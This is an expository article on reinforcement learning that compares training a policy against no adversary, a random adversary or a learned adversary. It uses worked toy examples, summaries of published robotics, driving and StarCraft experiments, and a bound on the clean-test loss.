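# Random and learned adversaries in reinforcement learning: why random opposition can make a policy worse

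## Protagonists, adversaries and what it means for a policy to be worse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and the controllers of walking robots, mostly in simulation. A program that has practised only in an undisturbed simulator can fail when the floor is slippery or the load is heavy. One remedy is to train it with an adversary, a second decision-maker that disturbs the learner so that it gets used to such difficulties. The adversary may act at random, or it may itself learn where the learner is weak. Random disturbance takes little computation, but sometimes it has no effect, and it can leave the learner worse than if it had practised alone, although direct evidence of such harm is thin and mixed. Much of the confusion about this comes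 from imprecise comparisons, so the terms need careful definition.

### One learner

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and is in a new state. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

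A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end such as a finished game or a fall. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Most environments involve chance, so we judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many episodes. Learning means changing the policy to raise that average. The environment responds to actions according to the probabilities P(s'|s,a), where P(s'|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. If these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

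### A second decision-maker

*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought Markov games, a model from game theory that includes an opponent, into machine learning. In each state s of a two-player Markov game, the protagonist (the agent whose policy we want to be good) chooses an action a, the adversary chooses an action b, and the next state is s' with probability P(s'|s,a,b). The reward may also depend on both actions. In the zero-sum version, the adversary loses whatever the protagonist gains. A Markov decision process is the special case in which the adversary has only one action in every state, as Littman later noted in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*.

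A game also collapses into a Markov decision process if the adversary has many moves but a fixed way of choosing among them. Let ν(b|s) be the probability that the adversary plays b in state s. Averaging over its moves gives

P_ν(s'|s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) · P(s'|s,a,b),

which has the form of an ordinary environment. The protagonist that trains against a random adversary is therefore solving a single-agent problem with noisier physics. An adversary that learns keeps changing ν, and with it the problem.

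Every Markov decision process has at least one policy that no other policy beats from any state, so "better" and "worse" have a plain meaning. Many Markov games have no such policy because, as Littman points out, performance depends on the opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always shows rock does well against someone who favors scissors but loses every round to paper. Game theory deals with this by judging each policy against the opponent it does worst against. The policy that does best by this standard is called the minimax policy. The standard ranks a sure draw against any opponent above large wins against some and large losses to others. Someone who expects never to meet the worst opponent may reasonably want a different standard. Either way, a claim that one policy is worse than another is incomplete without specifying the opponents.

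The names protagonist and adversary go back to Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots against a second agent that pushed them in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that an error in a simulator's physics acts on a robot like an extra force. By that reasoning, a policy that withstands random forces should also withstand a wrong friction value. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022) credit Pinto and colleagues with suggesting a random adversary for this purpose, although Pinto and colleagues argued for a learned one.

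### How an adversary can interfere

The most common kind of adversary pushes the protagonist or tampers with its actions. In one of the tasks that Pinto and colleagues used, the protagonist is a one-legged hopping robot and the adversary applies a force to its foot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two ways of tampering. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove. In the second, the robot always carries out a blend of the protagonist's action a and the adversary's action b, (1−α)a + αb, which resembles a steady force such as extra weight. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) has the adversary add a perturbation to the action, no component of which may exceed a limit ε. The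 adversary has no effect when α or ε is zero. Pinto and colleagues warn that if the adversary is too strong, the protagonist can never do its task. Two experiments with an adversary may therefore have little in common if the adversaries differ in strength.

An adversary can also have a body of its own. Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, had a simulated four-legged robot chase a floating dot that learned to escape. They capped the dot's speed slightly below the robot's, because a faster dot could have won by running in a straight line. Some dots learned to let the robot come close, then dodge and halt so that it ran past. The dot's reward was the growth in its distance from the robot. Tang and colleagues could not simply give it the negative of the robot's reward, since that would have taught it to run into the robot and end the episode before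 its losses mounted. A learned adversary is by definition one that reinforcement learning has trained to lower the protagonist's return, but in practice it may pursue a stand-in for that goal. (Tang and colleagues also trained both sides with an evolutionary search method in place of reinforcement learning proper; the roles are the same.)

In another arrangement, the adversary acts first and then hands control to the protagonist. Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) used this in *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, where a robot arm holds an S-shaped object hooked into an O-shaped one and has to pull them apart. The adversary controls the arm for a fixed number of steps at the start of each training episode. Its reward at each step is the negative of the return that the protagonist's value estimate predicts from the new state, so it moves the arm towards positions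 where the protagonist's predicted return is low. The protagonist then takes over without further interference.

The adversary can also act before the episode begins, by building the environment. In the maze task of *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), it places the obstacles between the protagonist and the goal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, discusses at length adversaries that falsify the protagonist's observations. False observations don't change the true state, so they do damage only if they change what the protagonist does, whereas a push changes everything that follows it.

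### What counts as a random adversary

A random adversary draws each move from a probability distribution that is set before training and does not change during it. The distribution does not depend on the protagonist's policy or on which moves would hurt the protagonist. Littman used such an adversary in a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid, where each player could step north, south, east or west, or stand still. The random opponent chose each of these five moves with equal probability throughout the million steps of training. The distribution need not be uniform, so an adversary that pushes the protagonist with normally distributed force is also random.

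Littman's learners also moved at random themselves, one time in five, to try actions they would otherwise have neglected. This exploration noise can produce motion that looks much like the work of a random adversary, but the learner records which exploratory action it took and can credit the outcome to that action. The adversary's move is often missing from the data. In the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues, the protagonist learns from states, its own actions and its rewards, so a shove shows up only as an unexplained difference in the outcome of the same action. Exploration noise also stops when the designer switches it off for the test.

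Domain randomisation is more like a random adversary, because it draws the environment's parameters, such as friction or mass, regardless of the current policy. But it draws them once per training episode, and they usually stay fixed until the episode ends. A protagonist with some memory can therefore work out from its first few steps how slippery the floor is and adjust its gait, whereas it can't predict the next shove from earlier ones if each is drawn independently. This difference disappears when the adversary builds the layout, since Dennis and colleagues' domain-randomisation baseline places obstacles at random, as a random adversary would.

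A learned adversary usually starts as a neural network with random weights, but it does not necessarily behave like a random adversary. Random weights still define a particular mapping from states to moves, so the network may push the robot the same way whenever the robot is in the same position. After the first update, the mapping is no longer arbitrary. Purves and colleagues did begin training with a truly random adversary, but they soon replaced it with a copy of the protagonist, which they refreshed at regular intervals. Their procedure as a whole is therefore training against a learned adversary, with an initial random phase.

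An opponent can also be chosen at random without playing at random. For each practice chase, Tang and colleagues picked a dot at random from a pool for the robot to pursue. Except for a motionless dot used in the first lessons, every dot in the pool had been trained for 200 rounds to escape the robot.

### Three ways to train and three ways to test

The protagonist can train with no adversary, a random adversary or a learned one. The finished policy can then be given a clean test without interference, a random test with a random adversary, or a worst-case test against an adversary newly trained to defeat that policy. This gives nine combinations of training and testing. For a meaningful comparison, the three protagonists need the same learning algorithm and training budget, and their policies must stay frozen during the test. Some critics of Littman's experiments asked why the agent should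 not keep learning when it meets a new opponent. Littman grants that separating training from testing is awkward but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that is good without further learning, which is also what most users of a robot controller want.

Ideally, the worst-case score would be the lowest return that any adversary could inflict. In practice, researchers train a challenger against the frozen policy and report the policy's return against it. The challenger may miss the most damaging strategy, so the true worst case is no better than the measured one, and a policy may look robust only because its challenger was weak.

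A random adversary hurts on a given test if the protagonist trained against it earns a lower return than the no-adversary baseline, by more than the usual variation between training runs. A return higher by more than that variation counts as a benefit, and any smaller difference counts as no effect. The same definition applies to success rates when experimenters report those instead of returns. A protagonist that beats the baseline but falls short of one trained against a learned adversary has still benefited, though less than it might have.

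A made-up example shows that the ranking of policies can depend on how they are tested. A robot must cross a yard by one of three routes, and an adversary can either shove it or hold still. The ledge gives a reward of 10 if the adversary holds still and 0 if it shoves, the path gives 8 or 3, and the detour gives 5 either way. A robot that trains alone will learn to take the ledge. Against a random adversary that shoves half the time, the ledge and the detour each average 5 and the path averages 5.5, so the robot will learn to take the path. A learned adversary will shove whenever that lowers the robot's reward, so the detour is the best choice.

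| Training | Route learned | Clean test | Random test | Worst-case test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Ledge | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Random adversary | Path | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Learned adversary | Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Training against the random adversary lowered the robot's score on the clean test from 10 to 8. It raised the score slightly on the random test and more on the worst-case test. With other payoffs, it can lower the worst-case score too. Each robot found the best route for the conditions in which it trained, so the lower score did not come from faulty learning.

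In real results too, how a random training partner compares with a learned one depends on the test opponent. Littman trained two soccer players with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state. One trained against a random opponent and the other against a second learner. When tested against the random opponent, they won 99.4 and 99.5 per cent of their games respectively, and the randomly trained player finished more games in the time allowed, 11,300 against 8,600. Against an opponent that Littman had programmed by hand, the randomly trained player won 26.1 per cent and the other 76.3 per cent. Neither won any games against newly trained challengers. Littman attributed the large gap against the hand-built opponent to luck and thought that a slightly different one could have reversed it. He did not train comparable players without an opponent, so the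 experiment cannot show harm in the sense defined here.

A more common mistake is to compare agents that took different tests. Purves and colleagues used a puzzle in which the agent must turn a row of digits into a target row while an adversary may change the digits too. One of their graphs compares agents that trained and took the test with a random adversary to agents that did both alone, and the agents with the adversary succeed less often. Because the adversary was also there during the test, where it roughly doubled the number of steps a solution took, the graph supports the conclusion that a random adversary makes the puzzle harder. It doesn't show what training against one does to a policy. In the yard, the same comparison would put 5.5 beside 10 and suggest that training against random shoves lowered the robot's score by 4.5. When both robots take the same test, the one trained against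 random shoves scores 2 points lower on the clean test and half a point higher on the random one.

Laux and colleagues avoided this problem in a maze experiment that accompanied their work with the robot arm. They tested every protagonist from starting points spread evenly over the whole maze, with no adversary present. The baseline reached the goal in 27.4 per cent of trials, and the protagonist trained with a random adversary did so in 28.1 per cent. Both figures had standard errors of more than three points, so training with the random adversary had no detectable effect.

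## What experiments with no, random and learned adversaries have measured

Few published experiments train one agent alone and another against a random adversary, then give both the same test. In those that do, the random adversary has helped or had no effect more often than it has done harm. In the maze experiment by Laux and colleagues, for example, it made no detectable difference. The most striking apparent harm comes from an experiment that did not give both agents the same test.

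### Two tasks in which random opposition seemed to hurt

Purves and colleagues built two tasks in which the agent receives a new goal in each episode and a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches that goal. In DigitFlip, a puzzle with a row of digits, the agent can either raise the digit at its current position by one, with the highest digit turning back to zero, or move to the next position. The adversary has its own position and the same two moves. In CLEVR-Play, the agent steers a small mass around obstacles to a target point. On each move, it changes the mass's velocity in one of eight directions or leaves the velocity unchanged. The adversary acts on the same mass after each of the agent's moves.

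Six agents trained in each of three conditions. The first group trained and took the test alone, and the second trained and took the test with a random adversary. The third group trained mostly against copies of themselves, in a procedure called IGOAL (Iterative Goal-Oriented Adversary Learning), and took the test with a random adversary. Each copy acts as an adversary because it has the opposite goal, such as reaching the row of digits furthest from the agent's target. In both tasks, the agents trained with a random adversary did worst, those trained alone did better, and the IGOAL agents did best.

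The first two groups took different tests, so the gap between them is not evidence of harm. Purves and colleagues did not test the solitary agents against the random adversary, or the randomly trained agents without an adversary. Either test could have isolated the effect of training.

The IGOAL agents did better than the randomly trained agents on the same test, but it is less clear how much of that lead came from the learned adversary. All these agents learned by hindsight experience replay, which stores a failed attempt a second time as if the state it reached had been the goal. The IGOAL agents used an improved version, which half the time picks the goal for which the agent's value estimate is most wrong. According to the article's text, the randomly trained agents used the plain version, but according to the caption of the DigitFlip graph, every agent used the improved one. If the text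 is right, better replay may explain part of the lead.

More surprisingly, the IGOAL agents outscored the solitary agents despite taking a harder test. Purves and colleagues reject the explanation that the IGOAL agents had merely learned to counter a particular opponent, since nobody can predict random moves. The advantage may be mostly that they learn faster. In a separate experiment on an easy version of DigitFlip, agents without an adversary eventually solved nearly every puzzle, and in CLEVR-Play they succeeded consistently after only 1,000 training steps.

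Purves and colleagues also tested agents against six stronger adversaries, which they had trained with IGOAL. Each adversary reached its own goals every time against random interference. The researchers drew one at random for each test episode. The IGOAL agents had not trained against these adversaries, but they did far better against them than agents trained without IGOAL, which made no meaningful progress.

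They attribute the gain to a curriculum, in which training tasks get harder as the learner improves. A copy of the agent is a clumsy adversary at first and becomes more disruptive as the agent improves. To check this explanation, they trained two agents in parallel. The first faced copies of itself, as before, while the second faced the first agent's policy. The two agents' success rates rose along almost the same path, so an agent can benefit without facing itself. This result fits the curriculum explanation but does not rule out others, because the adversary improved in both cases. A stricter check would add an agent that faces a strong adversary of constant skill from the start.

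*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) tested teams of three simulated agents that had to spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. Teams trained with a standard learning method had an average episode reward of −389 without interference and −488 when random noise was added to their observations. Teams trained against learned adversaries scored −390 under the same noise, about as well as the standard method did without it. As in DigitFlip, the drop from −389 to −488 is between two different tests, one without noise and one with it.

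### A driving study in which random opposition helped

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) gave differently trained agents the same three tests in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their protagonist drives a simulated car around a speedway. It receives the four most recent camera images and chooses among nine combinations of steering and speed. Driving fast along the middle of the road earns a small reward, and getting stuck or damaging the car incurs a penalty of 2.5. Pan and colleagues call this penalty the catastrophe reward and report it separately, as an average per episode.

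Every car first drove without interference for 550,000 steps. From then on, in the conditions with an adversary, the adversary took full control of the car for one step after every ten steps by the protagonist. The random adversary chose its actions at random, while the learned one had trained to lower the car's reward. Pan and colleagues delayed the interference because a protagonist that faced a learned adversary from the beginning could not earn any reward.

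Most of the cars used an ensemble of ten value estimates, which shared part of a neural network but learned from different samples of the data. Some also had a risk term, which made the protagonist less likely to choose actions on which the ten estimates disagreed, and the learned adversary more likely to choose them. The scores below are catastrophe rewards, so scores closer to zero mean fewer crashes.

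| Training | Clean test | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate, no adversary | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, no adversary | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random adversary | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble with risk term, random adversary | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble with risk term, learned adversary | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

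The fair comparison is between the three ensembles without the risk term. Training against the random adversary improved the score on every test. On the clean test, it cut penalties per hundred episodes from about 36 to 4, while training against the learned adversary cut them to 12. The learned adversary gave clearly better results on the other two tests. Which adversary is better to train against therefore depends on whether the car is expected to face sabotage.

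Oddly, random training brought its smallest gain, from −1.1 to −1.0, on the random test, the condition it had prepared the car for. Pan and colleagues give an "average best" score for each cell and no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.1 may well be chance. The clean-test gain of 0.8 is much less likely to be chance.

The choice of baseline also affects how much improvement is credited to the adversary. The randomly trained ensemble scored 2.0 higher on the random test than the car with a single value estimate, but the ensemble trained without an adversary scored 1.9 higher, so the random adversary added only 0.1. The adversary's effect can't be isolated in the cars trained with the risk term, because Pan and colleagues did not train a car with the risk term and no adversary.

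The adversarial test is also easier than a worst-case test. Pan and colleagues describe the opponent as a trained adversary, but it apparently wasn't trained anew against each finished policy. The true worst-case results could therefore be well below the numbers in the last column, including the −0.1.

### Teams with random noise and random actions

The largest set of comparisons on the same tests comes from cooperative learning, where several protagonists share a reward. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) used small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit is a separate agent with a limited view, and the team wins by destroying a game-controlled enemy squad. The teams learned with QMIX, a method that gives each agent its own value estimates and trains those estimates together through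 an estimate for the whole team.

All teams started from a QMIX model trained for a million steps and then trained for ten million more. The baseline team used ordinary QMIX with no adversary. Two teams faced random adversaries. One adversary added normally distributed noise to the observation of a randomly chosen unit at each step. The other made one randomly chosen unit take a random legal action on 30 per cent of steps. Another team faced ATLA, a learned adversary that also adds noise to observations but is trained by reinforcement learning to lower the team's reward.

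The random test combined the observation noise with the forced actions. Lee and colleagues also used several attacks designed to do damage. The Wolfpack attack strikes one unit and then the teammates whose behaviour changes most in response. The interaction-breaking attack, which Lee and colleagues designed, splits the team into two groups, hides each from the other and substitutes actions that disrupt their coordination. Further tests had no adversary, but the team started with less health or fewer units. The table gives average win rates, in per cent, across six battle maps.

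| Training | Clean | Random | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | 10% less health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 97.2 | 71.7 | 40.3 | 5.9 | 75.6 |
| Random observation noise | 97.5 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 5.0 | 76.9 |
| Random forced actions | 97.3 | 77.5 | 59.6 | 4.5 | 70.8 |
| Learned observation noise (ATLA) | 96.5 | 81.4 | 63.3 | 11.1 | 80.9 |

Every team won nearly all its battles on the clean test, so the type of training made little difference there. On the random test, both kinds of random training helped, and training against the learned adversary was barely better than training with random noise. Random training also helped against Wolfpack on all six maps, although neither random adversary targeted weak spots. These averages leave room for harm from random training only under the interaction-breaking attack and with reduced health, and the harm appears on particular maps.

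With nine mixed units a side, ordinary QMIX won 18.8 per cent of battles under the interaction-breaking attack, while the team trained with random noise won 7.3 per cent and the team trained with forced actions won 6.3 per cent. With eight marines a side and 10 per cent less health, ordinary QMIX won 54.3 per cent and the two randomly trained teams won 42.3 and 34.0 per cent. These drops in win rate exceed the usual variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 3 to 13 points. They meet the earlier definition of harm because the learner and the test were the same.

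Such losses were less common than gains of the same size. In the clean test and the five attacks, randomly trained teams did better than the baseline by more than ten percentage points in 24 of 72 comparisons, and worse by more than ten in two. In the tests with weakened teams, they did better by that margin in 11 of 52 comparisons and worse in five. Six of the seven losses were larger than the standard deviation of either team involved, but with 124 comparisons and only five training runs per team, chance could account for some of the losses.

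The team trained with forced actions accounted for four of the five losses among weakened teams. Training with random interference was therefore riskier when the environment changed in a way not covered in training than when a new attacker appeared. Training against a learned adversary can also do harm. With eight marines a side and one unit missing, the team trained against ATLA won 5.2 per cent of games, compared with 13.3 per cent for the baseline and 22.3 per cent for the team trained with forced actions.

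The kind of interference used in training also mattered. Training with observation noise was better preparation for an attack on observations on all six maps. Training with forced actions was better preparation on four maps for EGA, an attack that forces bad actions at critical moments. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same lack of transfer on a much larger scale. In 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, a team's tolerance of disturbed actions did little to predict its tolerance of disturbed observations or changed physics, so a single test is a poor basis for calling a policy robust. None of their teams trained against a random adversary, so the results don't show whether one helps or hurts.

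Lee and colleagues repeated part of the work in other settings and again found more benefit than harm. In a StarCraft variant that draws unit types and starting positions at random, the baseline with one of the three armies won 37.5 per cent of battles on the random test, compared with 70.3 per cent after training with noise and 65.6 per cent after training with forced actions. With another army, training with forced actions seemed to lower the clean score from 45.3 to 35.9 per cent. But the baseline's standard deviation was 11 points, and the team trained with forced actions won more battles under random interference (43.8 per cent) than without it, which suggests measurement noise. In a food-gathering task with ten agents, training with random observation noise lowered clean success from 97 to 93 per cent, a small loss but larger than the variation between runs.

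Lee and colleagues' method, which trains the team against the interaction-breaking attack, won between 78 and 92 per cent of battles under that attack. They also tried a version that hid random parts of each observation instead of the most informative ones, but kept the attack on actions targeted. With eight marines a side and one missing, this version still beat ordinary QMIX, though by less than the full method, so random interference here gave part of the benefit of targeted interference.

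### Random pushes on a four-legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, came closest to a proper worst-case test. They trained two walking policies in simulation for a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, one without pushes and one with random pushes that changed five times a second and reached up to 100 newtons, about a fifth of the robot's weight. They then trained a new adversary against each policy and gradually lowered its maximum force until the robot stayed on its feet.

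On the worst-case test, the policy trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than the one trained without them, although the learned adversary could still knock the robot over. Shi and colleagues then continued training this policy with learned attacks mixed in, and the resulting policy performed best against another new adversary. Because it had also trained for longer, the comparison does not show how much of the last improvement came from the attacks.

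They did not compare the three policies on undisturbed walking. They did measure how such extra training affected a different, more advanced controller's ability to follow speed commands. In that training, a learned adversary replaced the random disturbances 5 per cent of the time. The robot's average speed error changed by at most 0.008 metres per second on four kinds of terrain.

Shi and colleagues took a simple walking policy that had never trained with pushes and applied four kinds of random push within the same force limits: a constant force, a new force every two seconds, a force of maximum strength in a random direction, and a short impact. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, but a learned adversary made it fall every time. If a policy trained without an adversary already survives every random push, training with random pushes cannot improve its score on that test, however much the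 policy changes.

### The record by test

The table below compares training against a random adversary with training against none. The last column covers both trained adversaries and designed attacks such as Wolfpack. The table omits results from board and video games because an opponent is part of the task, and a baseline without one often has no clear meaning.

| Study | Clean test | Random test | Trained or targeted adversary |
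|---|---|---|---|
| Purves and colleagues, digit puzzle and steering task | No common test | No common test | No common test |
| Han and colleagues, landmark task | No common test | No common test | No common test |
| Laux and colleagues, maze | No effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pan and colleagues, driving | Benefit | Slight benefit, possibly chance | Benefit, spread unknown |
| Lee and colleagues, StarCraft II at full strength | No effect on most maps, benefit on one | Benefit on three maps, no effect on three | Mostly benefit or no effect, harm on one map |
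| Lee and colleagues, StarCraft II with weakened teams | Harm on three maps, benefit on two | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, four-legged robot | Not tested | Not tested | Benefit |

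## The right answer to the wrong opponent: harm that perfect learning would not remove

Even with unlimited training and an algorithm that never failed, a protagonist trained against a random adversary could score lower than the no-adversary baseline on a clean test, as in the yard example. With other payoffs, it could score lower on a worst-case test too. This is because it would have learned the best policy against the random adversary, which may not be the best policy under the test conditions.

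### How a random adversary disappears into the environment

Averaging over a random adversary's fixed move probabilities ν(b|s) gives, as before, an ordinary environment with transition probabilities P_ν(s'|s,a). If the reward also depends on the adversary's move, it is averaged in the same way, and the protagonist faces a single averaged problem:

R_ν(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) · R(s,a,b)

If a robot's step forward always succeeds on an empty floor, but an adversary knocks the robot sideways on one step in ten, the averaged problem is a floor where one step in ten goes sideways.

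*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that the optimal policy of the averaged problem is a best response to the fixed opponent, meaning the policy with the highest expected return against that opponent. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) describes the other players' moves in such a problem as "stationary noise". Some training methods for games rely on the same reduction. For example, the method in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) freezes the opponents, treats their behaviour as part of the environment and solves the resulting single-agent problem.

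The formula assumes that the adversary's move depends only on the current state. If the adversary holds each push for two seconds, its move also depends on its earlier moves. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a protagonist that cannot see the push then faces a partially observable problem. The protagonist still maximises an average over the adversary's moves.

### Three objectives

Write J(π, μ) for the expected return of policy π against an adversary with policy μ, and J(π, none) for its return without one. The three kinds of training then aim at different things:

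| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| No adversary | max over π of J(π, none) |
| Random adversary | max over π of J(π, ν), with ν fixed |
| Learned adversary | max over π of min over μ of J(π, μ) |

The last line is the minimax objective, which a real learned adversary only approximates. Schott and colleagues describe both an average and a worst-case objective in their survey, and warn that the worst case is only useful if the permitted disturbances are reasonable. If almost anything is allowed, the protagonist may end up choosing all actions with equal probability. Domain randomisation is similar to the random adversary in this respect. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal of domain randomisation as the highest expected return over a distribution of masses, friction values and other parameters, so it can neglect a rare but disastrous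 case for the same reason.

The optimal policies differ because the objectives give the same danger different weights. A trap that only an adversary can trigger has no weight in solitary training. In the averaged problem, its weight is proportional to how often random moves trigger it, which may be once in a thousand episodes. Under the minimax objective, it has full weight if a skilled adversary could trigger it every time.

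The averaged problem always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, whereas a minimax policy may have to randomise to avoid being predictable. A small game from Garrido-Merchán shows how much predictability can reduce the return. Play alternates between two states, with a discount of 0.9. In one state the players show coins, and the protagonist gains 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the other, the protagonist's first action gives a reward of 0 or 3 and its second gives 2 or −1, depending on the opponent's action. If both sides play perfectly from the coin state, the protagonist's expected return is 4.74.

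If the opponent plays its first action a quarter of the time in both states, the best response is to show the second side of the coin every time and always take the first action in the other state. This policy earns 13.29 against that opponent, but a skilled opponent who knows the policy can hold it to −5.26, ten points below what perfect play guarantees.

### Three routes and a gate

The coin game needs an opponent, so it has no clean test. A made-up example with three routes allows all three tests. A robot chooses a route, and the opponent, if there is one, sees that choice before moving.

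| Route | No opponent | Random opponent | Skilled opponent | Chosen after training with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 7 | 5 | No adversary |
| Gamble | 4 | 9 | −10 | Random adversary |
| Guarded | 6 | 6 | 6 | Learned adversary |

The gamble leads through a gate that the opponent controls. The agent wins a prize of 10 if the gate is open and loses 10 if it is shut. A random opponent leaves the gate open 95 per cent of the time, so the gamble's average reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. A skilled opponent always shuts it. Without an opponent, there is no prize behind the gate, and the route yields only 4.

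The robot that trains alone takes the plain route, and the one that trains against the random opponent takes the gamble. The gamble scores higher than the plain route on the random test (9 against 7), but lower on the clean test (4 against 8) and the worst-case test (−10 against 5). The robot that trains against a learned adversary takes the guarded route, which scores 6 on both the clean and worst-case tests. Random training therefore produces the worst of the three policies on both of these tests.

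In a thousand attempts to go through the gate, the robot will have found it shut about fifty times and lost 10 points each time, so the harm does not come from a lack of experience with the danger. Accepting the risk is the right choice given how its opponent behaves.

The harm depends on the numbers. If the prize is 7 instead of 10, the gamble averages 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 10 = 6.15 against the random opponent, which is less than the 7 from the plain route. The randomly trained robot then takes the plain route, as the baseline does, and the harm disappears from every test. The robot switches routes at a prize of about 7.9. With the original prize of 10, the harm also disappears if the random opponent leaves the gate open less than 85 per cent of the time. Harm occurs when a policy that scores well against random play scores badly in the test, and the averaged objective does not make that inevitable,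 or even likely.

### Excess caution and reliance on blunders

On a clean test, the protagonist typically does worse because it is too cautious. Random moves make a good course of action look dangerous, and the protagonist keeps avoiding it after the danger has gone. The robot in the yard example was too cautious in this way when it gave up the ledge for the path.

Random behaviour can have this effect even when nobody is hostile. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two partners each choose one of three actions and share the payoff. They get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and get nothing for any other mismatch. With a partner that chooses at random, the first action averages −3.33, because it risks the loss of 20, and the third averages 1.33. The learner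 therefore settles on the third, which can never yield more than 4, although it could have got 10 with a competent partner.

Caution learned in this way often helps on a worst-case test, where the danger is real and more frequent than in training. Reliance on an opponent's blunders hurts on such a test, because a random opponent makes mistakes that a skilled one would not, and a policy that depends on those mistakes fails when they stop. An agent that has played only weak opponents can learn the same reliance.

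A clear illustration involves no learning. In Hajishirzi's lecture slides *Expectimax*, a program plays the maze game Pac-Man by searching four moves ahead. One version assumes that the ghosts move at random and averages over their possible moves, while the other assumes that they will make the most damaging ones. Each version played five games against each kind of ghost.

| Planning method | Random ghosts | Hunting ghosts |
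|---|---|---|
| Average over ghost moves | 503, won 5 of 5 | −303, won 1 of 5 |
| Assume the worst | 493, won 5 of 5 | 483, won 5 of 5 |

Planning for random ghosts gained 10 points when the ghosts were random and lost 786 when they were not. Five games is a small sample, but the gap is large. The program calculated its moves from the rules, so flawed training cannot explain the gap. The result shows that the program relied on the ghosts' blunders, but not that planning for random ghosts was worse than planning without ghosts, because no version did the latter.

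Trained agents can show the same pattern. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against one baseline opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1 over twenty matches, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 against an agent trained by self-play. The researchers had hoped that practice on randomised imagined sequences from a learned model of the game would prepare the agent for unfamiliar opponents, but it did not. The baseline opponent wasn't a random adversary, so this is evidence about best responses in general.

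Relying on an opponent can also lower a clean score. The gamble earns 4 instead of 8 on the clean test because the robot relies on a prize that appears only when there is an opponent, not because it is cautious.

### How much a rare disturbance can cost on the clean test

When a random adversary seldom interferes, the averaged problem is close to the undisturbed one, so the policy that is optimal for the averaged problem can't do very badly when there is no adversary. To bound the loss, suppose the adversary interferes with probability at most e at each step, the discount is γ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and the protagonist's action.

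Start with a single policy π and compare its return without the adversary, V₀(π), to its return in the averaged problem, V_ν(π). From the same state, it earns the same immediate reward in both. The next states differ with probability at most e, and when they do, the rest of the return can differ by at most 1/(1−γ), the value of earning 1 at every step for ever. If D is the largest gap between the two returns from any state, then

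D ≤ γe/(1−γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γe/(1−γ)².

This is a case of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how far errors in a model of the environment can distort the estimated return of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also show how to get from one policy to a comparison of two. Let π₀ be the optimal policy without an adversary and π_ν the optimal policy of the averaged problem. The loss on the clean test is

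V₀(π₀) − V₀(π_ν) = [V₀(π₀) − V_ν(π₀)] + [V_ν(π₀) − V_ν(π_ν)] + [V_ν(π_ν) − V₀(π_ν)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π_ν is the best policy in the averaged problem. Each of the other two compares one policy across the two environments and is at most D. So

loss on the clean test ≤ 2γe/(1−γ)².

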